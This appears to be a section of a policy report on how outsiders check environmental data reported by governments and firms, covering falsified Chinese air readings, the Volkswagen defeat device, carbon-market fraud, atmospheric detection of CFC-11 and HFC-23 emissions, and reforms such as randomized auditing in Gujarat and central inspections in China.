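Pollution was almost certainly lower on monitored days because somebody was trying to stay within the limit. Weather does not follow a six-day schedule, and few other influences on pollution do. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days was absent around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared after the EPA or a state retired a site. It exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard.

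Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate this, since they know the latest readings and factories usually do not. Cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy if the warning would start on a monitored day. But warnings are rare, so this amounted to roughly one extra warning per thousand monitored days, too few to explain much of the gap. The satellite data do not show who was responsible for the rest.

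The monitors in that study could have been perfectly accurate. A state agency can also switch a monitor off, because federal rules typically let each one miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings. In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A pollution monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

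Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether that monitor also tended to stop on other days when officials expected dirty air. They used 21 pollution alerts that the city issued between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally produced data on 88 per cent of scheduled days, but this rate fell by 28 percentage points on alert days.

The researchers then tested 1,359 monitors across the country, comparing how each one behaved around real alerts and around randomly chosen dates. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor was more likely to look suspicious in a county that already failed the federal standards. Estimates based on satellite data and atmospheric models suggest that fine-particle pollution exceeded the level of the annual standard on 23 per cent of the days for which these monitors' data were missing.

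EPA officials offered Mu and colleagues an innocent explanation, that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers reply that such maintenance should finish before the pollution arrives, whereas these monitors missed the peaks. Their evidence is a reason to inspect particular monitors but would not be enough to convict anyone.

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company behaving differently when tested. It fitted diesel cars with software that recognized a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On ordinary roads the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements taken with portable instruments while driving the cars. For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions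 explained the results. It admitted using the software in September 2015. The road measurements showed that the laboratory results were unrepresentative, but not that the company had caused the difference deliberately.

### Identifying who was responsible

Like air samples that expose a breach of the ozone treaty, statistical tests on data supplied by a local government can reveal a problem without showing who in the government knew about it. A technician, the head of a monitoring station or a mayor could have caused the break in the data at China's blue-sky threshold. Ghanem and Zhang attribute it to the cities rather than the national centre that compiled the data, because the centre had no stake in any city's grade, a judgement based partly on conversations with the centre's own officials. The centre had all the figures needed to find the break, but this does not prove that anyone there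 looked for it or told the ministry.

Criminal investigations can go further. Police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an in October 2016 for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into air-quality detectors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Such investigations need the power to enter buildings, seize records and question employees. A foreign government normally has none of these powers, so it depends on the state whose officials are under suspicion to investigate them.

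### False reports in China's carbon market

China opened a national carbon market for power companies in July 2021. Each company must surrender allowances to cover its emissions, so reporting lower emissions saves it money. The emissions figure depends partly on laboratory tests of the coal the company burns. The companies pay outside firms for tests and advice, and other firms verify the results.

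In March 2022 the environment ministry accused four of these service firms of helping emitters falsify data (Hou 2022, *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*). One laboratory in Liaoning province had issued monthly test reports although its clients had not supplied samples every month, according to China Daily. At SinoCarbon, a verification company in Beijing, employees signed reports on checks they had not taken part in. S&P Global noted that the cases ranged from incompetence to active falsification. Unlike the statistical studies, the ministry's inspections identified particular firms and what each had done.

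Penalties for false reporting were small at the time. Sustainable Investor put the maximum fine at 30,000 yuan, although a company that failed to correct its figures could also lose allowances. Xue reports in *China strengthens state control on carbon emissions trading* that companies had traded 440 million tonnes of allowances for 24.9 billion yuan by the end of 2023, an average of about 57 yuan a tonne. At that price, the maximum fine equalled the cost of allowances for about 530 tonnes of emissions, while a large coal power station emits several million tonnes a year.

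The central government has since toughened the penalties. In August 2023 China's highest court and prosecutor's office made agencies that falsify carbon data liable to criminal punishment, CGTN (2023) reported. A regulation that took effect in May 2024 increased the penalties for fabricated data. China Daily's *Strict penalties show country’s commitment to emissions cuts* (2026) explains that the government revised the regulation again in August 2026. A company that obstructs an inspection now faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, and the managers responsible can face personal fines of up to 50,000 yuan.

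The same revision introduced a fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan for failing to surrender enough allowances on time. This gives companies a stronger reason to obtain allowances, but also to under-report emissions if they are short. A company might prefer the fine for obstructing inspectors to the larger fine for a shortage, unless the authorities could prove the shortage without its cooperation.

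Reliable data matter more as China's carbon market grows. The market now covers about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 65 per cent of the country's emissions, according to Global Times' *China’s cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes* (2026). The central government still relies on local authorities to run much of it. For 2026, the ministry told provincial environment departments to list the companies in the four industries covered, as Liu (2026) reported in *China MEE Issues Notice on 2026 National Carbon Emissions Trading Market Operations*.

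Recent checks in Chongqing, a city of provincial rank, found hundreds of problems with the data that power companies file. The companies must submit supporting records every month. District and county officials check that the filings are complete, a city agency examines their technical content, and the ministry then inspects a sample. In its review of the 2024 filings, Chongqing's environment bureau reported that the districts and counties had found 65 problems and the city agency another 286. The city agency sent filings back 203 times, although only 32 companies were involved, and returned those of two companies 14 times each.

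The main problem was missing records or records that did not support the figures. A rejected filing was not necessarily falsified, and the city's checks were more demanding than the districts'. Even so, a central government relying only on the district checks would have missed most of the known problems.

Inspectors were still finding fabricated measurements outside the carbon market in 2026. In April, officials in Shenzhen found that a testing firm had included moisture readings in three reports without taking samples, according to an order by the Pingshan branch of the city's environment bureau (2026). They used video recordings of the firm's tests as evidence. In June, officials in Datong, a city in Shanxi province, investigated a vehicle-testing company after the central ministry sent them a list of suspicious cases. The company's staff had faked a reading by putting an engine's oil-temperature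 sensor in a container of hot water, according to the penalty decision by Datong's environment bureau (2026). The local bureau, rather than the ministry, collected the evidence and imposed the penalty.

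## Treaty breaches found in the atmosphere: CFC-11 and HFC-23

Scientists have checked what governments report under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, by measuring gases in the atmosphere. A foreign government cannot seize a Chinese factory's records, but its scientists can measure the factory's emissions when they blow across the border. For two gases, CFC-11 and HFC-23, scientists found far higher emissions than the official reports implied.

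Manufacturers once used CFC-11, which destroys ozone, to make insulating foam. The treaty banned CFC-11 production worldwide from 2010, but some factories made it anyway. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics. Factories may still make HCFC-22, but under the treaty's Kigali Amendment, governments must have the HFC-23 destroyed "to the extent practicable". A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

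### From air samples to emissions

To estimate the world's emissions of a gas, scientists measure its concentration at remote sites, where winds have mixed the air thoroughly. They then use the relation

emissions = yearly increase in the atmosphere + amount that broke down during the year.

In 2023 the concentration of HFC-23 rose by 0.97 parts per trillion to 36.8. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the increase was about 12,000 tonnes. HFC-23 lasts about 220 years on average, so roughly 1/220 of the 456,000 tonnes in the air, or 2,100 tonnes, broke down that year. Emissions must therefore have been about 14,100 tonnes, a figure calculated without any data from factories or governments. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) gives 14,200 tonnes, plus or minus 700,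 based on a fuller model.

Concentrations are higher in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, so most of the gas must come from the north. To find the region, researchers need stations closer to industry. One is at Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju Island, which often receives air from eastern China. When polluted air arrives, the reading rises above its background level. A computer model of the winds traces the air back over the places it crossed and estimates how much emissions from each would raise the reading.

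Suppose the air has crossed only one region, and the model shows that emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year from that region would raise the reading by 2 parts per trillion. If the reading rises by 10 parts per trillion, the region is emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year. Usually the air has crossed several regions, so researchers look for the combination of regional emissions that best fits a long series of readings under different winds, a method called *inverse modelling*.

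Atmospheric measurements can trace emissions to a province but seldom to a factory, and they miss emissions from places where the wind rarely blows towards a monitoring station. An AI training run releases no distinctive gas, so outsiders would have to look for other signs, such as a data centre's power use.

### CFC-11: a banned chemical returns

According to government reports, production of CFC-11 had ended by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still held a large stock, called the *bank*, which would leak for decades. With no new production, the concentration of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen faster, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly.

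In May 2018 scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Global emissions had averaged about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–12 before rising to about 70,000, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021). Other governments therefore learned of the problem about five years after it began.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the source to eastern China, using readings from Gosan and the Japanese island of Hateruma. It estimated that the region's emissions rose from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–12 to 13,400 in 2014–17, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise is about half of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, because much of the world has no station close enough.

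Emissions of two related gases point to new production of CFC-11 in eastern China, rather than leaking foam alone, which could have raised emissions if, for example, builders had demolished many old buildings at once. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another banned gas, CFC-12, alongside it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China changed in a similar way to those of CFC-11.

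Campaigners supplied evidence that air samples could not provide. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London-based campaign group, published *Blowing It*, an investigation of China's foam industry. Eighteen companies in ten provinces had told the EIA's investigators that they used CFC-11. It appealed to them because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam.

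China's environment ministry responded with a national inspection campaign. The government told the treaty's other parties that inspectors had visited more than 1,100 companies in 2018 and found CFC-11 at ten. The two samples are hard to compare because EIA had looked for likely offenders and companies had time to hide their stocks before the inspectors came. But China's published findings did not account for the thousands of extra tonnes in the air.

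CFC-11 emissions still fell. In 2019 eastern China released about 5,000 tonnes, less than before the problem began, and global emissions were back to about 52,000 tonnes. The discovery and the crackdown that followed are the obvious explanation, but may not be the only one. NOAA dates the decline in eastern China's unreported production to 2017–18, so it may have started before the announcement. Global emissions did not drop until 2019, which is more consistent with a reaction to the announcement.

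The CFC-11 already in new foam remained after production stopped. By 2019 the bank of stored CFC-11 in eastern China was between 46,000 and 112,000 tonnes larger than before 2013, and it will leak for years.

The case fits Putnam's description of involuntary defection fairly well. Beijing had banned CFC-11, had little to gain from a cheap foam ingredient, and acted once the breach was public. But the air measurements do not show whether officials in Shandong or Hebei already knew about the factories, or whether the ministry could have found them sooner.

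### HFC-23: a by-product that escapes

For 20 years up to 2014, officially reported HFC-23 emissions agreed well with atmospheric measurements. Towards the end of that period, a United Nations carbon-credit scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, rewarded plants in developing countries for destroying the gas and required outside verification. Most of this destruction took place in China.

From 2015, a few developing countries reported that their plants were destroying or reusing much more HFC-23, with the increase eventually exceeding 15,000 tonnes a year. Emissions should have fallen sharply, but they rose to a peak of 16,900 tonnes a year in 2018–19. In 2023 they were 14,200 tonnes, and official reports do not account for 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes of that. The unexplained gas has about the same warming effect as 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

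The table compares emissions in 2023 with official reports, using figures from Montzka and colleagues and from the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), which advises the parties on industry. The reports for Europe and Australia went to the UN climate convention and cover more sources than the others. The European report is for 2022.

| Area | Measured from the air (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) |
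|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 | 900 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 230 | 0 |
| Western Japan | 100 | less than 1 (all of Japan) |
| North-western Europe | 150 | 20 |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |
| United States | no estimate | 44 |
| India | no estimate | 0 |

Eastern China accounts for about 40 per cent of the unexplained emissions. As a proportion of reported emissions, the discrepancy is about as large in north-western Europe as in China, but the amounts are far smaller.

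Measurements from inside China also support the figure for eastern China. Researchers using a station at the Guangzhou Institute of Geochemistry, in southern China, estimated emissions of 6,700 tonnes a year for 2021–22, with a margin of error of 3,100 tonnes either way. Even the bottom of that range is several times what China reported.

Other sources of HFC-23 are too small to explain the global gap. Montzka and colleagues estimated that less than 220 tonnes a year forms from other gases in the atmosphere. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that all the sources it knew of, including chip factories, fire extinguishers and plastics plants, add between 500 and 2,500 tonnes to what governments report. That still left about 10,000 tonnes unexplained in 2024.

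Secret factories are also an unlikely explanation. Hyeri Park and colleagues (2023), in *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015*, compared emissions with information on HCFC-22 production and concluded that known plants were the more likely source. Plants worldwide generate about 2 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 they make. Measured emissions from eastern China exceeded what China reported by 4,700 tonnes. To emit that much, secret plants would have had to make about 235,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in a year, a fifth of the world's reported output.

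The known plants destroy much of the gas. Governments reported that plants destroyed or reused 23,000 tonnes in 2023, about twice the unexplained emissions. Even if false claims of destruction explained all of those emissions, about half of the reported amount would still have been destroyed or reused. Chinese plants generated about 19,200 tonnes that year, and China reported emitting 900 tonnes, which implies that the plants kept 95 per cent of the gas out of the air. If all 5,600 tonnes measured over eastern China came from these plants, the true share was at most 71 per cent.

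### How a plant can report almost nothing

A plant can report zero HFC-23 emissions without falsifying data. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel gives the example of an operator that tests the main vent four times a year. If the gas is going to the incinerator during all four tests, they will detect none, no matter how much escapes when the incinerator stops. Some HFC-23 also leaves the site in other products. HCFC-22 plants sell hydrochloric acid, and if it contained 0.02 per cent HFC-23, about 700 tonnes a year would escape worldwide after the acid left the plants.

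India, which has reported zero since 2021, described its method to the panel as

quantity sent for incineration + closing stock − opening stock.

This adds up only the gas that plants have captured, so it leaves out gas that leaks before reaching a storage tank or the incinerator's meter.

China calculates emissions as the amount of HFC-23 generated minus the amount destroyed, stored, sold or converted into other chemicals. The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either can change it substantially. If plants generated 5 per cent more than the 19,200 tonnes they recorded, true emissions would be about 1,860 tonnes, twice the reported figure. But to explain the whole discrepancy, the errors would have to add up to about a quarter of all the gas generated, which is a lot to attribute to careless measurement.

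Since 2021, China's environment ministry has sent technical and financial experts to every HCFC-22 plant each year to check its figures, and China bases its treaty reports on their findings. But some plants did not sample the gas daily, because it contains dangerous hydrofluoric acid, and there was no national rule for estimating emissions. The experts adjusted the estimates using their own experience. After training more than 120 plant staff and local officials, the ministry brought its first accounting standard into effect in March 2026, which was too late to affect any published measurement.

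Under indirect verification, the national regulator checks the plants. Another state relying on this would have seen that qualified experts visited the plants every year, and would have had little reason to doubt the reported total. The air measurements cast doubt on that total, but they cannot show which plant released the gas or why. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel concludes that only inspections of individual plants, by their operators or national authorities, can establish how completely each plant measures its emissions.

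### Why CFC-11 was easier to stop

An inspector who finds newly made CFC-11 at a foam factory has found an offence. HFC-23 is legally present at every HCFC-22 plant, so an inspector there has to establish how much escaped over a year. Even then, it is unclear how much is too much, because the treaty requires emissions to be destroyed only "to the extent practicable" and sets no numerical limit.

Some authorities have put a number on the treaty's requirement to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, expects emissions of about 1 tonne of HFC-23 per 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 produced. The same ratio has been a legal limit in the US since October 2022. World emissions in 2023 were about 12 tonnes per 1,000, assuming all the HFC-23 came from HCFC-22 plants. China's 2021 notice to its plants repeats the treaty's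 phrase, so a plant that left its incinerator idle during repairs could argue that it had done what was practicable.

The offenders in the two cases also differed. A foam-maker could switch to a legal chemical at a modest extra cost, and a local government would lose little by closing a workshop that refused. HCFC-22 plants are large, lawful businesses that supply other industries. They have to run incinerators to destroy HFC-23, for which there is little demand, and they no longer receive the carbon credits that once paid for this. Local officials probably have more reason to be lenient with these plants than with foam workshops.

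The central government could blame the CFC-11 emissions on criminals and take credit for catching them. But its own experts had checked the HFC-23 figures, so accepting the air measurements would mean admitting that they had missed most of the emissions.

Eastern China's emissions did fall, from about 8,000 tonnes in 2019 to 4,600 in 2021. Most of that fall came before China was bound by the Kigali Amendment, which it accepted in 2021. Emissions then stopped falling. They were 5,600 tonnes in 2023, though the rise is within the margin of error.

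In September 2026 China's vice-minister of ecology and environment, Xu Bijiu, said that the country had exceeded its targets under the Kigali Amendment, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). Xu's figures were for the production and use of HFCs, which the amendment limits separately from by-product emissions. Those figures could be accurate while far more HFC-23 escapes than China reports.

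### Places that nobody measures

China has attracted most of the attention partly because it lies upwind of Gosan. Regional estimates account for only 43 per cent of global HFC-23 emissions in 2023, or 6,100 of 14,200 tonnes. Five countries that report generating the gas (Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States) have no estimate from air measurements for any year since 2019.

These countries are unlikely to be the source of all the missing gas, unless they generate much more than they report. Together they accounted for 7 per cent of reported generation in 2023, or about 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released every tonne, the location of more than 6,000 tonnes of emissions would still be unknown. Some may come from parts of China that Gosan does not cover, and some from plants that understate how much HFC-23 they generate, a figure that governments supply voluntarily.

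The five unobserved countries together reported an average of about 50 tonnes of HFC-23 a year to the treaty's secretariat for 2022 and 2023. Yet the United States and Russia alone reported about 1,000 tonnes to the UN climate convention for 2022. The difference needs explaining, but it does not prove that either set of reports is false, because the convention's figures include other uses of HFC-23, such as chip-making. Outsiders can check such reports against atmospheric measurements for China, but not for these five countries.

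Closer observation can also reveal problems in countries with strong regulators. A Belgian plant that used an electrical process to make fluorine chemicals turned out to be a notable source of HFC-23. The operator cut its emissions substantially after the source was discovered, and the plant closed in 2025.

The treaty's parties have so far responded to the HFC-23 gap mainly by asking for information. In *Decision XXXVII/2* (Ozone Secretariat, November 2025), they asked the two advisory panels for more analysis and invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to describe their methods voluntarily. They also invited countries to examine their own emissions "as appropriate". The decision names no country and does not use the treaty's non-compliance procedure. Four parties (China, the EU, Peru and Russia) sent further information. In *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025), EIA complained of a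 "disappointing lack of urgency from many governments" at the November meeting.

The parties met again in Kigali in November 2026. They encouraged one another to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, again voluntarily, and asked the science panel for another report, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South. The talks covered who would govern and pay for the stations, share the data and bear liability. A station's measurements may embarrass its host country. The parties could not agree on arrangements for host countries, so they adopted no decision on the stations. For now, other governments have no regional air measurements to check India's report of zero against.

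## Trials and reforms that made local reporting more honest

Air samples can show that a country's official figures are wrong, but a government that wants better figures needs people at the plant or monitoring station who have a reason to report honestly. India and China have tried several ways of giving them one. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers studying China's reforms have had to compare places before and after a change, or places that the change affected differently, so other influences are harder to rule out.

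### Auditors who did not depend on the plant

India's national laws set minimum pollution standards, but the states do nearly all the enforcement. Gujarat's pollution control board oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, the plants most likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to take measurements. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor.

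An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees (then about $800), but plants paid auditors about 24,000 on average. At that price, an auditor who took every sample would probably lose money, and one who reported violations might also lose the client. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the board's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit reports by private audit firms. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

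Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one and auditors had less to gain from a reputation for leniency. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit regardless of what they reported, which was enough to cover real measurements. Engineering colleges then revisited plants without warning and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. The colleges never audited plants of this kind, so they had no clients among these plants to protect.

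In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

and combined the errors into one score per auditor. If an auditor reported 140 units, the repeat visit found 200, and the standard deviation was 100, the error was −0.6. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Falling from the top group to the bottom cost an auditor 17,500 rupees per audit, nearly three-quarters of what plants normally paid for the whole job.

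Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the scheme depended on one another. Without repeat visits, auditors could have taken the higher fee and still invented their readings. Repeat visits alone would not have stopped plants from rehiring lenient auditors, so auditors also had to be assigned at random.

The engineering colleges also revisited some plants under the old rules and found that much of the reporting there was false. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, to about 5 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came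 from the auditors' working conditions, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

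The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The board was also most likely to punish those plants severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. The new audits made detection more likely, but plants that expected no serious penalty had little reason to respond.

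The trial cannot show how much each part of the scheme contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but all the auditors in the scheme became eligible at the same time. Roughly 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted no audit report in a given year. Two years may also be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually start colluding with the auditors they were checking.

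A more basic limitation is that the trial did not test whether a central government could get accurate figures from a state that preferred false ones. The Gujarat board, which counts as a local government in this report, wanted accurate figures. The trial therefore showed how a willing local regulator can get them from plants, but not how New Delhi could get them from an unwilling state.

### Readings sent straight to the centre

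Chinese cities had been altering the air-quality readings on which the central government graded them. The government then ordered cities to connect their monitors to a national network, the first group by 1 January 2013 and the second by 1 January 2014. Stations sent their readings to the ministry in real time, and software raised an alert if neighbouring stations reported conflicting readings. A daily average for PM10 particles now required 20 hours of valid data instead of 12.

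The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so a sudden jump in the figures when a city joined the network would suggest earlier under-reporting. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, looked for such jumps at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of airborne particles showed no jump.

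The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that joined on their deadline. Some cities that joined earlier might have picked a season when cleaner air would hide the change. The researchers also checked that the stricter 20-hour rule did not produce the result.

Of the 74 cities with enough data to study separately, 33 had a clear increase, and in 12 cities the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps, but the size of the jump had no clear relation to the share of a city's officials convicted of corruption. This pattern is better explained by officials falsifying figures because they were struggling to meet their targets than by general dishonesty.

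Seven to 12 months after cities joined, their reported pollution was still well above its earlier level, compared with cities that had not yet joined. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) call the increase "lasting" in the published version of the study, but this comparison covers only the first year.

Automation made it harder to change a reading after the instrument had taken it. But city environmental bureaus still ran the stations, and people could distort readings by spraying water near a sensor or blocking its air intake. In 2016 the environment ministry took the stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to operate them. The ministry paid the companies and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that none would grow too close to local officials.

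Cities found another way to reward their operators. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) examined 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus had awarded to the six companies for other work, such as monitoring in industrial zones. Before the reform, a given city and company in the sample had a 12.5 per cent chance of signing a contract in any quarter. Afterwards, the chance rose by about 17 percentage points more for a city's own operator than for the other companies. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

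After a city signed such a contract, pollution reported by its stations fell, but satellite estimates did not. Local bureaus also took less action against air polluters within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with those 30 to 45 kilometres away. The researchers roughly estimate that the contracts cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the improvement that outsourcing had brought in these cities.

The cities that signed these contracts were already more polluted, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one. A city might also innocently hire its operator because the company already works there, but that would not explain why its official readings then improved while the satellite estimates stayed the same. An obvious remedy is to ban operators from taking other work in the cities they monitor, although Fisman and colleagues speculate that a ban might have discouraged companies from bidding.

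### Cleaner water above the monitors

Even accurate monitors can mislead if officials clean up only the monitored places. He, Wang and Zhang explain that China's central government installed several hundred water monitors along major rivers and used the readings to help decide local officials' promotions. Because rivers carry pollution downstream, a monitor detects waste only from factories upstream of it.

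*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares factories immediately upstream and downstream of these monitors. The upstream factories emitted 57 per cent less pollution and were 24 per cent less productive, according to *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a summary from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. The upstream factories were less productive mainly because they invested more in equipment to reduce pollution.

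Selective enforcement is the most plausible explanation for the productivity gap between factories a short distance apart on the same river. The gap appeared only in 2003, when the central government announced new targets, and the stricter regulation reached only a few kilometres upstream. Other differences between the factories, such as the kind of goods they make, would not readily explain this pattern. Selective enforcement also means that weak capacity was not the main reason for the pollution downstream, because the same officials could control similar factories when the results counted towards their promotion.

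Officials can neglect whole pollutants in the same way. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues found that rules for the Yangtze concentrated on one measure of water quality, chemical oxygen demand. Local officials had little reason to spend money reducing other, more harmful pollutants. The rules also pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste affected more of the river.

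More monitors would shrink the blind spots, but officials may still exploit those that remain. In a policy bulletin, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) judged that China's monitoring network was too sparse to prevent this and recommended combining official readings with satellite data, mobile monitors and observations by the public.

### Inspection teams from Beijing

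China's central government has also sent its own inspectors to look for violations. Between December 2015 and late 2017, teams drawn mainly from the environment ministry and the Communist Party's central office spent about a month in each of mainland China's 31 provinces. They made unannounced visits to companies and set up hotlines for complaints. They passed the complaints to city environmental bureaus to verify under the teams' supervision.

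Such a short burst of strict enforcement is often called *campaign-style enforcement*. This one led to penalties for more than 29,000 companies and discipline for almost 18,000 officials. The fines totalled 1.4 billion yuan, an average of less than 50,000 yuan per company.

Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, studied whether pollution stayed down, using sulphur dioxide readings from the air monitors nearest to 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. Because inspection teams visited provinces at different times, the researchers could compare cities under inspection with cities that were not. Sulphur dioxide fell by about a quarter during the visits, then gradually rose again. Six to eight months after the teams left, it was no longer measurably below its starting level. The paper's final estimates were a fall of 25 to 52 per cent and a reversion of 54 to 62 per cent.

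About 80 per cent of the plants already had scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from chimney gas but are expensive to run, so they could easily cut emissions for a short time by switching them on. To estimate how much of the drop in sulphur dioxide came from lower output instead, Karplus and Wu used nitrogen oxides as a rough guide to how much electricity the plants generated. Around plants without equipment to remove these gases, nitrogen oxide levels fell by only 3 to 7 per cent during the inspections. Lower output could therefore explain only a small part of the drop in sulphur dioxide, and most of it must have come from plants switching on their scrubbers.

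Pollution returned fastest around plants owned by the central and provincial governments. These plants outrank the city bureaus that are supposed to regulate them. Beijing had launched the campaign but left the follow-up to officials with little power over some of the largest polluters.

Beijing could also see pollution returning, because the automated monitors sent it the readings. Karplus and Wu suggest that the central government may have been reluctant to override local authority permanently, or may have wanted the inspections mainly to gather information. It may also have wanted to be seen to act while shifting the blame to local governments. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

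Other studies of the inspections differ on which pollutants fell and for how long. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found lower levels of particles and carbon monoxide but no significant change in sulphur dioxide, and described the overall effect as "rather limited". *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* found that PM10 and sulphur dioxide were lower from the second to the fifth month after the teams left, while nitrogen dioxide was higher.

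Some of the disagreement may arise because Karplus and Wu used only monitors near power plants. China was also tightening emission limits for these plants during the same years. Researchers who do not fully separate the two policies could attribute to the inspections a lasting improvement that the new limits caused.

Changes inside companies may last longer. In *The Effectiveness of Sinking Regulation*, Huo (2024) used data on listed companies from 2012 to 2020 and found that heavy polluters' investment in their subsidiaries in a province fell permanently by about 8 per cent after the inspectors arrived. A study by Gu and Liu found that inspected heavy polluters improved their "green" productivity, which takes pollution into account as well as output. According to the study's publisher, Inderscience (2026), the gain came mainly from cleaner technology, not from temporary production cuts.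 Replacing equipment is harder to undo than switching on a scrubber for a month. But investment and productivity are only indirect evidence of air quality.

The central government has since made the inspections a regular institution. It began a second round in 2019 and included two centrally owned companies. New regulations in May 2025 gave the system a higher legal status, according to PolicyCN's *new round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules* (2025). That month, teams went to five provinces and three large state-owned power companies. Central inspection of these companies deals with the problem of plants that outrank the local regulator.

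Inspectors still find old problems. *Inspectors rip cities over air pollution management* (Hou and Yuan, 2025) reported that in June 2025 inspectors criticized three cities in Inner Mongolia and Shandong for bringing in heavily polluting industries without limiting their capacity. *Environmental inspection teams release findings* (Li, 2025) reported that the final findings described improvement in all five provinces and three companies, along with remaining challenges. These are the inspectors' own judgements, not independent measurements.

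Another round of inspections began in May 2026. According to China Daily, ministerial-level officials usually lead the teams, which report to a group headed by a vice-premier. Karplus and Wu raised the possibility that plants might be more willing to pay for permanent improvements if they expect inspectors to return, but they had data only on the first round.

### Which remedies worked, and for how long

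| Remedy | Who paid the checker? | Did data bypass local officials? | How long did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audit trial | A central fund raised for the trial | No, auditors reported to the plant and the state board | Pollution was still lower six months after the last audit |
| Automated air monitors | Cities still ran the stations | Yes, once the instrument had taken a reading | At least 7–12 months |
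| Private station operators | The environment ministry, though cities could offer other contracts | Yes, but the operator could still alter readings | Much or all of the gain disappeared in cities that gave their operator other work |
| Central inspections | The central government and the Communist Party | Partly, since city bureaus verified complaints | Sulphur dioxide near power plants rose again within months; other results are mixed |

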